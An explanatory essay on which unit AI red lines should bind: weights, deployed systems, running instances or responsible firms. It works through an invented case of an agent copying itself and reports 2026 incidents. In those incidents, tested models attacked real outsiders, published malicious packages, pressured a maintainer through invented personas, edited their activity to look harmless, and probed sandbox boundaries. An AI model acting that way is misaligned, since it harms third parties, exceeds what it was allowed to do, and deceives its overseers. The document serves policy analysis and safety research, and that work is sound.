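# Whether AI red lines attach to model weights, deployed systems, individual instances or responsible actors

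## What a finding of breach must name

An AI red line is a prohibition on some behavior or use of artificial intelligence that its proponents intend to hold without exception. Proposed red lines include bans on helping someone build a biological weapon and on breaking into computer systems. A breach finding is a ruling by a court, regulator or treaty body that someone or something has crossed such a line, and the unit of charge is whoever or whatever the finding names. The unit is obvious for a burglary but often not for AI, because several firms may have made parts of the software that acted, and many copies of that software may be running at once.

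In a hypothetical case, a laboratory called Marram trains a model and puts it online for anyone to download. Quayside, a firm in another country, downloads it, trains it a little further on records of network repairs, and connects it to a command line and a store of passwords. Quayside then rents servers in a third country and runs forty copies there, each looking after a different customer's computers. One customer, a shipping company, has told its copy to keep the booking site online whatever happens. One night, without anyone asking it to, that copy transfers the model and its surrounding software to a stranger's machine and starts a duplicate of itself there. The other thirty-nine copies carry on with their repairs. Every country involved has signed a rule that AI must never copy itself without human approval.

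A finding of breach must name who or what broke the rule. One running copy did the copying, but it has no bank account or legal address. Marram's work is in all forty copies, but the other thirty-nine did not break the rule. Quayside supplied the passwords, and the shipping company wrote the words "whatever happens". At least three states stand behind the firms, which is not unusual. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on the Dutch government's website, acknowledges that the most capable models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact".

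### Forbidden uses and forbidden behaviors

Most safety regulation accepts some risk and requires people to keep it low. Red lines instead come from the tradition of the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that these treaties rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition, not just management. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions".

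Such a prohibition needs a clear boundary. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others ask that the forbidden conduct be measurable, that any violation be obviously unacceptable, and that the rule apply in the same way everywhere. They concede that several of their own examples fall short. Whether advice on weapons is effective, for instance, depends on what the person asking already knows. Self-copying meets these criteria better because it consists of identifiable actions. The OECD.AI essay contrasts it with "power-seeking", where a dangerous grab for resources is hard to distinguish from an ordinary attempt to finish a task faster.

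Both essays divide red lines into rules on use, which restrict what people do with AI, and rules on behavior, which restrict what AI does no matter who asks. Surveillance can break either kind. A city that uses an AI system to track everyone in its public squares breaks a rule on use, even though the system works exactly as its makers intended. In the World Economic Forum piece's example of a rule on behavior, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks through tools with little supervision) must not spy through webcams, even when spying would help with a legitimate request.

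The distinction between rules on use and rules on behavior matters here because every use has a user. Whoever drafts a rule on use already has a defendant in mind and can rely largely on penalties after the event. A rule on behavior affects how engineers design the system, so it may also require proof of safety before release, but it does not identify a defendant. Quayside's customer did not want a duplicate on a stranger's machine. The duplication was still a breach, since the rule applies regardless of who asked, but the customer's wishes do not show whether the fault lay in the weights, the tools or the combination. Sometimes one event breaks both kinds of rule. If a stalker tells an agent to watch a neighbor through a webcam and the agent obeys, the stalker has committed a forbidden use and the agent has shown a forbidden behavior, so two findings on the same facts could properly name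 different things.

A rule can also forbid a capability, something a model could do if someone tried to make it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the international debate on red lines centers on capabilities, while the national rules it surveys are mostly about use. If anyone had breached a capability rule, it would have been Marram, on the day it released the model, months before any copy misbehaved.

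### The parts and the people

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing nodes with a number for the strength of each connection between them. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce the network's mistakes. The weights are the final numbers, and in the invented case they are the large file that Quayside downloads. To use the weights, a computer also needs the architecture, the plan of layers and operations that specifies how to apply them. Weights and architecture together make a model.

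People rarely use a model on its own. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. A deployed system, such as Quayside's repair service, is one or more models plus the instructions, tools, memory, filters and interface through which they act. The scaffold is the part of the system that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated steps. Quayside's scaffold takes a command the model has written, runs it on a server, returns the result and prompts the model for the next command.

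An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context and history, such as the copy that looked after the shipping company. A run is one attempt by an instance at a task, from start to finish. Counting instances is easier than deciding how many agents they make up. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes a fictional agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a network. The question is whether the law is dealing with one agent or seventeen. The paper proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, which it says are hard to isolate in practice.

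Developers can also derive new models from existing ones. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model by training it on additional data; a hospital might do this with a large collection of X-ray images. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which transfers abilities without copying weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used reasoning produced by its R1 model to fine-tune other models, including DeepSeek-V3. Bengio and colleagues put the reported cost of that fine-tuning at about $10,000, compared with the hundreds of millions it now costs to develop a leading system from scratch. How far a charge against a parent model extends to models derived from it is a separate dispute.

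Four roles go with these objects. A developer trains a model, as Marram did. A modifier changes its weights, as the hospital did with its X-rays. A deployer puts a model into a working system. A shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model is a deployer even if it never changes the weights. A user gives the system its tasks, as the shipping company did. The same firm can hold several roles. OpenAI is the developer of GPT-5 and the deployer of ChatGPT, and Quayside is a modifier and a deployer.

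### Where the model ends

Quayside added several things to what it had downloaded, and a charge against "the model" covers only some of them. A tribunal needs a test to decide which. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that definitions were often ambiguous or inconsistent, especially about where a model ends and a system begins. They then built their own test from a 2024 OECD memorandum, whose description suggests three marks of a model: the system needs it to turn inputs into outputs, its parameters change during training, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. In their shorter version, something is part of the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters, which for practical purposes means weights.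 They also include the architecture, because the parameters cannot produce an output without it.

| Element | Belongs to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model | Training produced them |
| Architecture | Model | The weights cannot work without it |
| Attached fine-tuning adapter | Model | It holds trained numbers and works only together with the base model |
| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) | System | It is text, with no trained parameters |
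| Retrieval database (documents the system looks up as it answers) | System | It holds data, with no trained parameters |
| Interface | System | It connects the model to the outside world |

The adapter is the entry most likely to matter in a dispute, because fine-tuning can leave the original file unchanged. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, the modifier freezes the downloaded weights and trains a small set of extra numbers, the adapter, that attaches to them. If Quayside used this method, it could truthfully say that the file on its servers was identical to Marram's. That is no defence under the test, because the adapter is part of the model and adding it changed the model.

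If Quayside had put the same repair records into a retrieval database, it would have changed only the system, even if the service behaved much the same way. The test classifies parts by how they were made and does not measure how much they matter. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and do not claim to settle when a modification is large enough to create a new model.

Filters are harder to classify. A filter that blocks a list of words is plainly part of the system, but many filters are trained networks. Sun and colleagues class these as part of the model in some cases, but elsewhere they treat output filters as system components. Their own rule for combinations is the most likely way to reconcile the two. Under that rule, trained parts form a single model when they work together on one output and cannot do that job separately, so a trained filter that can do its work alone would be a second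 model inside the same system. They also leave open whether an agent's tools belong to its system. A red line on agents almost has to cover tools, because Quayside's copy could not have gone anywhere without a command line.

Product labels are a poor guide to what a finding of breach must name. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4. Anthropic also switched from "model card" to "system card" with Claude 3.7, whereas Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering. A complaint that names "the model" because the documentation uses that word may therefore cover several things, some of which are not part of the model under the test.

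### Four questions that hide in one

"Marram's model crossed a red line" combines separate claims about what triggers the rule, what evidence proves the breach, who is answerable, and what the remedy acts on. Each of these claims can concern a different unit, such as the model weights, a deployed system, an individual instance or a responsible actor.

Lawyers already distinguish a statute's trigger, the fact that brings someone under it, from the duties that follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this distinction in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would mostly prefer a trigger based on the firm, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. But they also describe a hybrid in which a property of one model brings its developer under the law, and the developer's duties then extend to risky activities that have nothing to do with that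 model, such as guarding valuable algorithms against theft. There is no single answer to whether such a statute regulates models or companies, and the statute does not need one.

Three disputes that Sun and colleagues recount show that the other questions can have different answers. None concerned a red line in the strict sense, so they are evidence only of how authorities divide up such a case. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model, which makes them deployers, and they argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in that model. The court instead examined their changes to the system prompt, their configuration of the safety constraints and their design of the interaction. The evidence therefore came from the system, and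 the court held the two developers responsible but did not find the model's maker at fault.

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the model behind ChatGPT, but its order restricted the ChatGPT service in Italy, not the model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures and new rights for users, and the authority later fined the company €15 million. OpenAI never said publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in training. If traces of those data were in the weights, nothing in the outcome is known to have removed them. OpenAI was both developer and deployer. If two firms had been involved, the authority would have faced a harder problem, because its order would have stopped the deployer's service over something that only the developer could repair.

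A remedy can also apply to only one component of a system. Clearview AI, an American company, matches photographs of faces against a database that by 2024 held more than 50 billion images. Its settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union restricted access to the database but let Clearview keep selling the recognition algorithm without the data. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the stored face data as personal data still linked to identifiable people, and Clearview may not operate there. Differences in privacy law explain most of that divergence, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the remedy for the same product covered one component under the settlement and the whole business in the other jurisdictions.

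A finding in Quayside's case could name a different unit at each step. The trigger is an act by a deployed system. The best evidence is the log of a single instance, which is on a rented server in a country where neither Quayside nor Marram has an office. Quayside is the party most likely to be held responsible, because it changed the model and gave it the passwords. The remedy depends largely on tests that nobody has done yet. If Marram's original model does not copy itself when given the same tools and instructions, the adapter is the likely cause, and Quayside should withdraw it from all forty copies. If the original also copies itself, removing the adapter will achieve little, and the remedy should target the command line instead.

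Nothing requires the four units to match. Courts fine haulage companies for what one driver did in one truck, and this is widely accepted. A problem arises when a finding against one unit carries a remedy that cannot reach the cause. Deleting the duplicate on the stranger's machine would fully answer a charge against that instance, but thirty-nine others would still run the next morning with the same adapter and passwords. An order against Marram's weights would be too broad. It would affect every firm that had downloaded them, including those whose systems have no command line, and it could not recall the files already on their disks.

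## What existing red-line proposals attach to

Two of the best-known red-line proposals contain nearly the same ban on self-copying, yet they would lead to different charges in Quayside's case. One is worded as a rule about the AI system, while the other forbids people to develop or deploy a self-copying system.

### Four texts and their subjects

The older of the two is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists. The subject of each of its five red lines is "No AI system" or "No AI systems", but the lines restrict different things. Those on self-copying, cyberattacks and deception restrict what a system is "able to" do. The line on power-seeking restricts the actions a system takes, and the line on weapons restricts how much it helps somebody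 else.

The words "be able to" make the capability itself a breach. Quayside's forty copies were set up alike, so if one could copy itself, presumably all forty could, and all were in breach before anything happened. A complainant would need test results, and the log of that night would only be supporting evidence. Marram's downloadable file probably isn't in breach, since weights can do nothing until someone gives them a computer to act on.

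Other parts are worded more loosely. For example, an AI system must not "violate" the biological or chemical weapons convention, but only states are parties to those conventions. The proposal's signatories presumably meant that a system must not help anyone do what the conventions forbid.

The red lines in the statement apply to AI systems, but the scientists who signed it also recommended obligations for developers and governments, though they had no power to impose them. Developers should demonstrate in advance that their systems will not cross the lines. Governments should register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Access to global markets should depend on an international audit of each country's regulations, so a whole country could lose access.

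The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and the policy organization The Future Society, urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. The organizers' examples all start with "Prohibiting", nearly always followed by something people do, such as using, releasing or deploying a system, even in the examples listed as AI behaviors. For instance, their version of the self-copying rule prohibits "the development and deployment" of systems that can replicate without explicit human authorization.

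Under this wording, specific parties could be held responsible. Quayside plainly deployed such a system. Marram developed a model that became part of one, but it is unclear whether that counts as developing the system. The shipping company only gave the agent its task. It neither developed nor deployed the system, so it would not be held responsible. However, the organizers do not endorse any particular red line, and they leave exact definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

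In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines behind closed doors at the Seventh Athens Roundtable in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026, collects their suggestions, which apply to different things. One would prohibit AI systems from producing responses that help someone build a biological weapon. Another would make it illegal to deploy systems with "superhuman persuasion". A third would ban self-improvement, including the real-time updating of model weights.

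The suggestions on steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text, show how much it matters what a red line attaches to. One bans secret coordination through such messages. Another bans the deployment of any model that shows the ability to do it. A third bans the ability itself, but only in models being considered for critical infrastructure. Releasing a model that could hide messages but had never done so would break the second ban but not the first. It would be unfair to read these notes as a draft law, since the participants did not all agree on them. Many participants also warned that red lines could end up purely symbolic without technical means of verification.

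*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is much closer to a legal text. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters offer it as an illustration, since they are not experts in international law. Its central prohibition applies to "Each Party", meaning each state that joins. A party must not build artificial superintelligence and must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so.

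The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot reasonably wait for proof of that ability, so the treaty presumes that AI development is an attempt to build superintelligence if it exceeds the treaty's limits and a new international agency has not authorized it. The limits apply to inputs, mainly the number of operations used in training and the size of computer clusters.

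Any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to be monitored. Each H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision the drafters use, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Even at full speed, they would take twenty years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The limit is meant to make an illegally large training run impractically slow on unmonitored hardware.

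The draft treaty is the clearest of the four texts about its unit, but it fits Quayside's case badly. Quayside's fine-tuning was a training run under the draft because it adjusted parameters, and its legality would depend on its size and on whether the agency had authorized it. The copying that night adjusted no parameters, so it was not a training run. The treaty is designed to stop anyone from building a new kind of AI, which makes it less useful against misbehavior by a model that already exists.

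| Text | Subject of the prohibition | Bound party | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement, 2024 | "No AI system" | None directly; developers carry the burden of proof | Usually an ability, sometimes an action or its effect |
| Global Call, 2025 | None; the examples begin with "Prohibiting" | Unnamed; implicitly whoever develops, releases, deploys or uses the system | A human act, often involving a system with a dangerous ability |
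| Athens Roundtable report, 2026 | Varies: systems, models, deployment, access | Mostly unstated | Varies: outputs, abilities, connections, uses |
| Draft treaty | "Each Party" | States | Building superintelligence, or unauthorized development above the limits |

### What national law could supply

National law might offer negotiators more settled wording. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Josephine Schwab and four colleagues, tests this in nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier AI developer. The team searched for rules on general-purpose AI up to July 30, 2026. They read the primary texts of 101 instruments, from criminal statutes to strategies and unpassed bills, and had outside experts check the results. They found 127 prohibitions.

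Schwab and colleagues sorted these red lines by target. They counted 90 use prohibitions, which restrict what someone does with a system; 24 capability prohibitions, which restrict what the system can do; and 13 outcome prohibitions, which cover a harmful result regardless of design or intent. Use prohibitions were nearly four times as common as capability prohibitions.

Dividing the prohibitions simply into behaviors and uses would have put almost all of them under uses, because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of people and companies. A red line on AI behavior therefore tends to become a rule about a person when it is written into law. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, ten of which come from the United Arab Emirates.

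Existing definitions give little help in deciding what a red line should attach to. Of 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a related class, half describe a model and only four describe a system in the EU's sense. The rest mix the terms, describe a service or refer simply to "AI". Only the EU separates model from system in binding law. Elsewhere, a prosecutor often could not tell from the definition whether the rule was meant for a company like Marram or one like Quayside.

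Even where jurisdictions worry about the same danger, their rules look for different facts. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to loss of control, and each would send an investigator of Quayside's case somewhere else:

- Emirati ethics instruments rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans, so the investigator would look for a victim.
- The Australian state of New South Wales has an assessment framework with limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches, which points to the design of Quayside's service.
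- India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions. Here the question is whether anyone approved the copying, and whether copying was a critical action.
- The EU's code of practice contains a commitment not to proceed in certain circumstances, which would turn attention to a developer's decision to go ahead.

The researchers concluded that national practice "largely" could not supply the material for an international agreement on red lines. They found one prohibition on helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. No prohibition included a capability threshold for when it took effect, and 56 percent did not specify who would notice a breach.

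The study left out the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from, and all military and national-security rules, which may contain some of the missing prohibitions. Its sample was also not meant to be representative. But its conclusion seems right for the countries it covers. They could contribute a good deal of experience in prohibiting uses of AI, but very little in writing a capability rule that a court could apply.

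### Diplomacy in late 2026

On November 23, 2026, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted it within a year. That would be almost a year after the Global Call's deadline, and the framework would not be a list of prohibitions. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include independent evaluation of "advanced AI models". The outline does not specify who would be responsible for a failure.

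Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said yes when asked if an AI laboratory should pay for a break-in at a Barbadian bank by one of its agents. She also agreed that Barbados should be able to block the laboratory's models with a "kill switch". Her answers make the laboratory liable for the agent's act and apply the cutoff to the models. This works well if the laboratory runs the agent itself, but it leaves open who pays when a company like Quayside runs it instead.

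Talks in Paris earlier that month had also treated models and companies separately. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, French President Emmanuel Macron said that participants backed independent public assessments of advanced models and accountability for developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed the resulting call and promised shutdown mechanisms, and that CeSIA thought the call was too weak. The Paris declaration on the Government.nl site adds that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone, which is true but does not identify who would be liable.

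US President Trump has rejected global regulation of AI, and in September he brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed on one narrow point, that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

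That agreement largely avoids the question of what a red line attaches to. It requires a human to make the decision, so it would be breached if no human did, whether the fault lay in the weights or the surrounding system. A breach could still be hard to prove because, as participants at the Athens Roundtable pointed out, a human may be present and merely rubber-stamp what the machine proposes.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact", a broad statement about human control that Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These headings leave open whether the compact would apply to model weights, deployed systems, individual instances or responsible actors, and the wording is still to be negotiated.

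### Should the unit stay vague?

A reasonable argument for leaving vague what a red line attaches to is that agreement comes sooner. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, the campaign's organizers said they had left out the word "extinction" to build the broadest possible coalition. They weren't discussing what red lines attach to, but the same reasoning applies. Holding developers responsible may lose the companies' support, and holding deployers responsible may lose the support of countries that mostly buy their AI from abroad.

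Narrow wording can also go out of date. The superintelligence treaty proposal warns that a ban on machine learning alone could encourage researchers to invent methods outside the definition. It cites the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as a precedent for settling details later, since that treaty left each country to arrange the specifics of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

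Nobody can judge whether a rule has been breached if it doesn't specify the unit it applies to. The rule on self-copying in Quayside's case has this gap, because its subject is "AI". Marram's government could say that the published weights cannot copy anything. Quayside's government could say that its company's service behaved properly in thirty-nine cases out of forty, and that one faulty copy is not the service. The country with the servers could say that it merely hosted a machine. All three could be sincere, and a tribunal could not use the text to choose between them.

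The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks. The treaty left the details of inspection for later, but its first article already specifies which states are barred from transferring weapons and which weapons the ban covers. The precedent therefore supports postponing procedures and perhaps numerical thresholds, but not the choice of what the rule covers and who is accountable for following it.

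Vagueness is reasonable in a political declaration meant mainly to get governments talking, but the Global Call asks for red lines that are operational and enforceable. An agreement of that kind should at least name what inspectors will test and who must answer for the result, even if fewer parties sign it.

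## Why one model behaves differently in different systems

Quayside's case is invented, but investigators faced real cases like it in the summer of 2026. In five incidents, AI models being tested attacked the computers or accounts of people who had nothing to do with the tests. In each incident, the model's environment made the attack possible, and the model went further than anyone had asked.

### The British test

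The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what leading models can do. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. An agent had to work alone over many steps to find a protected piece of data in the network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs acted on the live internet against real people and organizations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

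In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped everything within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

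None of these agents broke out of a sealed environment. AISI had given them internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no solution within its limits. AISI was the deployer here, in the same sense as Quayside, and it accepts that its choices partly enabled what happened. (Whether Britain would have to answer for it as a state is a separate legal question.)

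The counts suggest that the configuration wasn't the only cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44. The comparison is rough because the runs used two ranges, only some had the faulty prompt, and they weren't independent, since later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind. Still, in some runs the agent attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

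### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, involving seven runs and four Claude models. One outside firm built all the exercises. Anthropic's filters against hacking were off, as is usual in such tests, and no prompt specified which systems were off limits. According to the prompts, the Claude models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* identifies the firm as Irregular and adds that the same mistake had let OpenAI models hack a real target.

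Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Opus 4.7 did not find the data it was looking for on the intended target, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. It attacked that company in four runs, and in the worst one it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

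The other two incidents each began when an exercise broke down. An unreleased research model lost its target because the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, concluded that the internet it had reached was a replica, and broke into an outsider's system. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target and tried to give up, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile it accessed an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information.

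When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, saying the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew that reading, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found that the models had read the evidence selectively in order to carry on, and had been reckless. Within six weeks, Anthropic had treated the same seven runs, or most of them, first as evidence of a fault in the configuration and then as evidence of a fault in the models. Much of this change came from experiments.

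### Same weights, different surroundings

A run leaves a transcript of the instructions, the results from each tool, the model's actions and the reasoning it wrote before acting. What a model does next depends on its weights, the text in front of it and chance. Investigators can therefore cut the transcript just before a harmful step, change a line, and have the same model continue from there many times, a method called resampling. If the harmful step becomes rarer, the original line contributed to it. When the continuation lasts more than one step, another model simulates the tools' replies, so nothing reaches the real internet.

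Anthropic did this with three of its incidents, and the three models responded to different changes.

Opus 4.7 had already written that the company it was attacking was real. Adding a business registration record as further proof barely changed its behavior. The model kept engaging with the company's systems in 67 percent of reruns, compared with 69 percent with the transcript unchanged. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and nearly all of that was only reading pages and data. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. One sentence about scope in the original instructions might well have prevented this incident, and leaving it out was a fault in the system.

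Once Anthropic added a line allowing the research model to end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, the model gave up in every rerun from the point where its target disappeared. In the real incident, the model had backed off after recognizing the company's name. When Anthropic reran it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so judging the weights by the incident log alone would make them seem more cautious than they are.

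Mythos 5's behavior was the hardest to change. Anthropic inserted signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. A flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, although in 22 percent of reruns it then searched for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder about scope stopped it in 90 percent of reruns when it was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40 percent when it was three steps old. Some contexts therefore restrain Mythos 5, but a deployer can't ensure that the right sentence is always the most recent one.

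AISI ran similar experiments on its own incident, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). A test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves, but AISI examined the model separately from AISI's security because people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks outside test environments too.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, an agent periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and had no part in the exercise. With about four of these added, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would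 harm someone, but it still attacked in every sample even with all 16. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Five of the other six models in this comparison also attacked frequently in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would do harm. The wording of the question affected the size of the gap between their answers and their actions. This is a problem for anyone who vets a model by interviewing it, because a question-and-answer session and a long task are different systems built on the same weights, and good conduct in one is weak evidence about conduct in the other.

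### Same surroundings, different weights

Investigators can also keep the transcript unchanged and give it to a different model. Anthropic took the Mythos 5 transcript, cut it just before the model committed to publishing the package, and had nine models take the next step. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of reruns. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, held back in about 85 percent, and Opus 5 held back in all of them. Much of the fault in that incident therefore seems to lie in Mythos 5's weights.

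Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version trained without them, which its employees found much more usable and which did only slightly worse in alignment tests. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behavior.

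But the ranking reversed on the research model's transcript. At the point where that model had started to attack its neighbors on the network, Mythos 5 held back in about 38 percent of reruns and Opus 5 in almost none. A tribunal with only one of the transcripts would judge Opus 5 safer or more dangerous than Mythos 5 depending on which one it had. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because each rerun covered a single step and started from a history that in most cases another model had written. But the reversal still makes it hard to think of dangerousness as a fixed quantity stored in the weights.

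Anthropic also built two sets of simulated tests that start from the beginning. The first had hacking exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. The second had ordinary software and data work that a model could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, and Anthropic counted attempts to cross that boundary.

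| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to cross a sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Mythos 5 did far worse than the others in the hacking exercises, while the older Sonnet 4.6 was worse at staying inside a sandbox. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. Newer models also don't always improve on older ones. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks at a higher rate than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

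### Two models in two configurations

An experiment that changes only the model or only the system configuration can mislead, because the effect of one may depend on the other. Testing all four combinations of two models and two configurations avoids this problem.

In Quayside's case, the two models would be Marram's original and the version that Quayside adapted with its repair records. The two configurations could have the same tools and differ only in their instructions. One would use the shipping company's order to keep the site online "whatever happens", and the other would use a milder order to call an engineer if the agent gets stuck. The numbers in the table below are invented. They show how many times out of 100 runs the model tried to copy itself to another machine, and each row shows one possible set of results.

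| Where the fault lies | Original model, mild order | Original model, "whatever happens" | Adapted model, mild order | Adapted model, "whatever happens" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the adapted model | 1 | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| In the instructions | 1 | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Only in the combination | 1 | 2 | 3 | 42 |
| In either one alone | 1 | 40 | 41 | 42 |

The last column is 42 in every row, and it is the only column the incident provides evidence about. Quayside's adapted model was running under the shipping company's order that night, so the log fits all four explanations equally well. Only results from the other three combinations, which nobody was using, can distinguish between the explanations.

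If the adaptation causes the self-copying, the adapted model copies itself often under either order and the original hardly ever does. If the instructions cause it, both models copy themselves under the harsh order and neither does under the mild one. If only the combination causes it, neither change has much effect alone. The adaptation raises the count from 1 to 3 and the harsh order raises it from 1 to 2, so if the two effects added up, the last column would show 4 instead of 42. The other 38 cases occur only when the adaptation and the harsh order are combined. In 100 runs, a difference as small as 1 against 3 could be chance, but the difference between 4 and 42 is too large to be.

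A comparison of two configurations is evidence about the model only if the model could have misbehaved in both and had a reason to behave better in one. Suppose the tribunal compared Quayside's service with one that had no command line or network connection. Neither model could copy itself in the second service, so both would score zero there, and the configuration would seem to matter enormously whatever the weights were like. Anthropic's edits meet the condition, since Opus 4.7 could still reach the real company after reading the operator's note.

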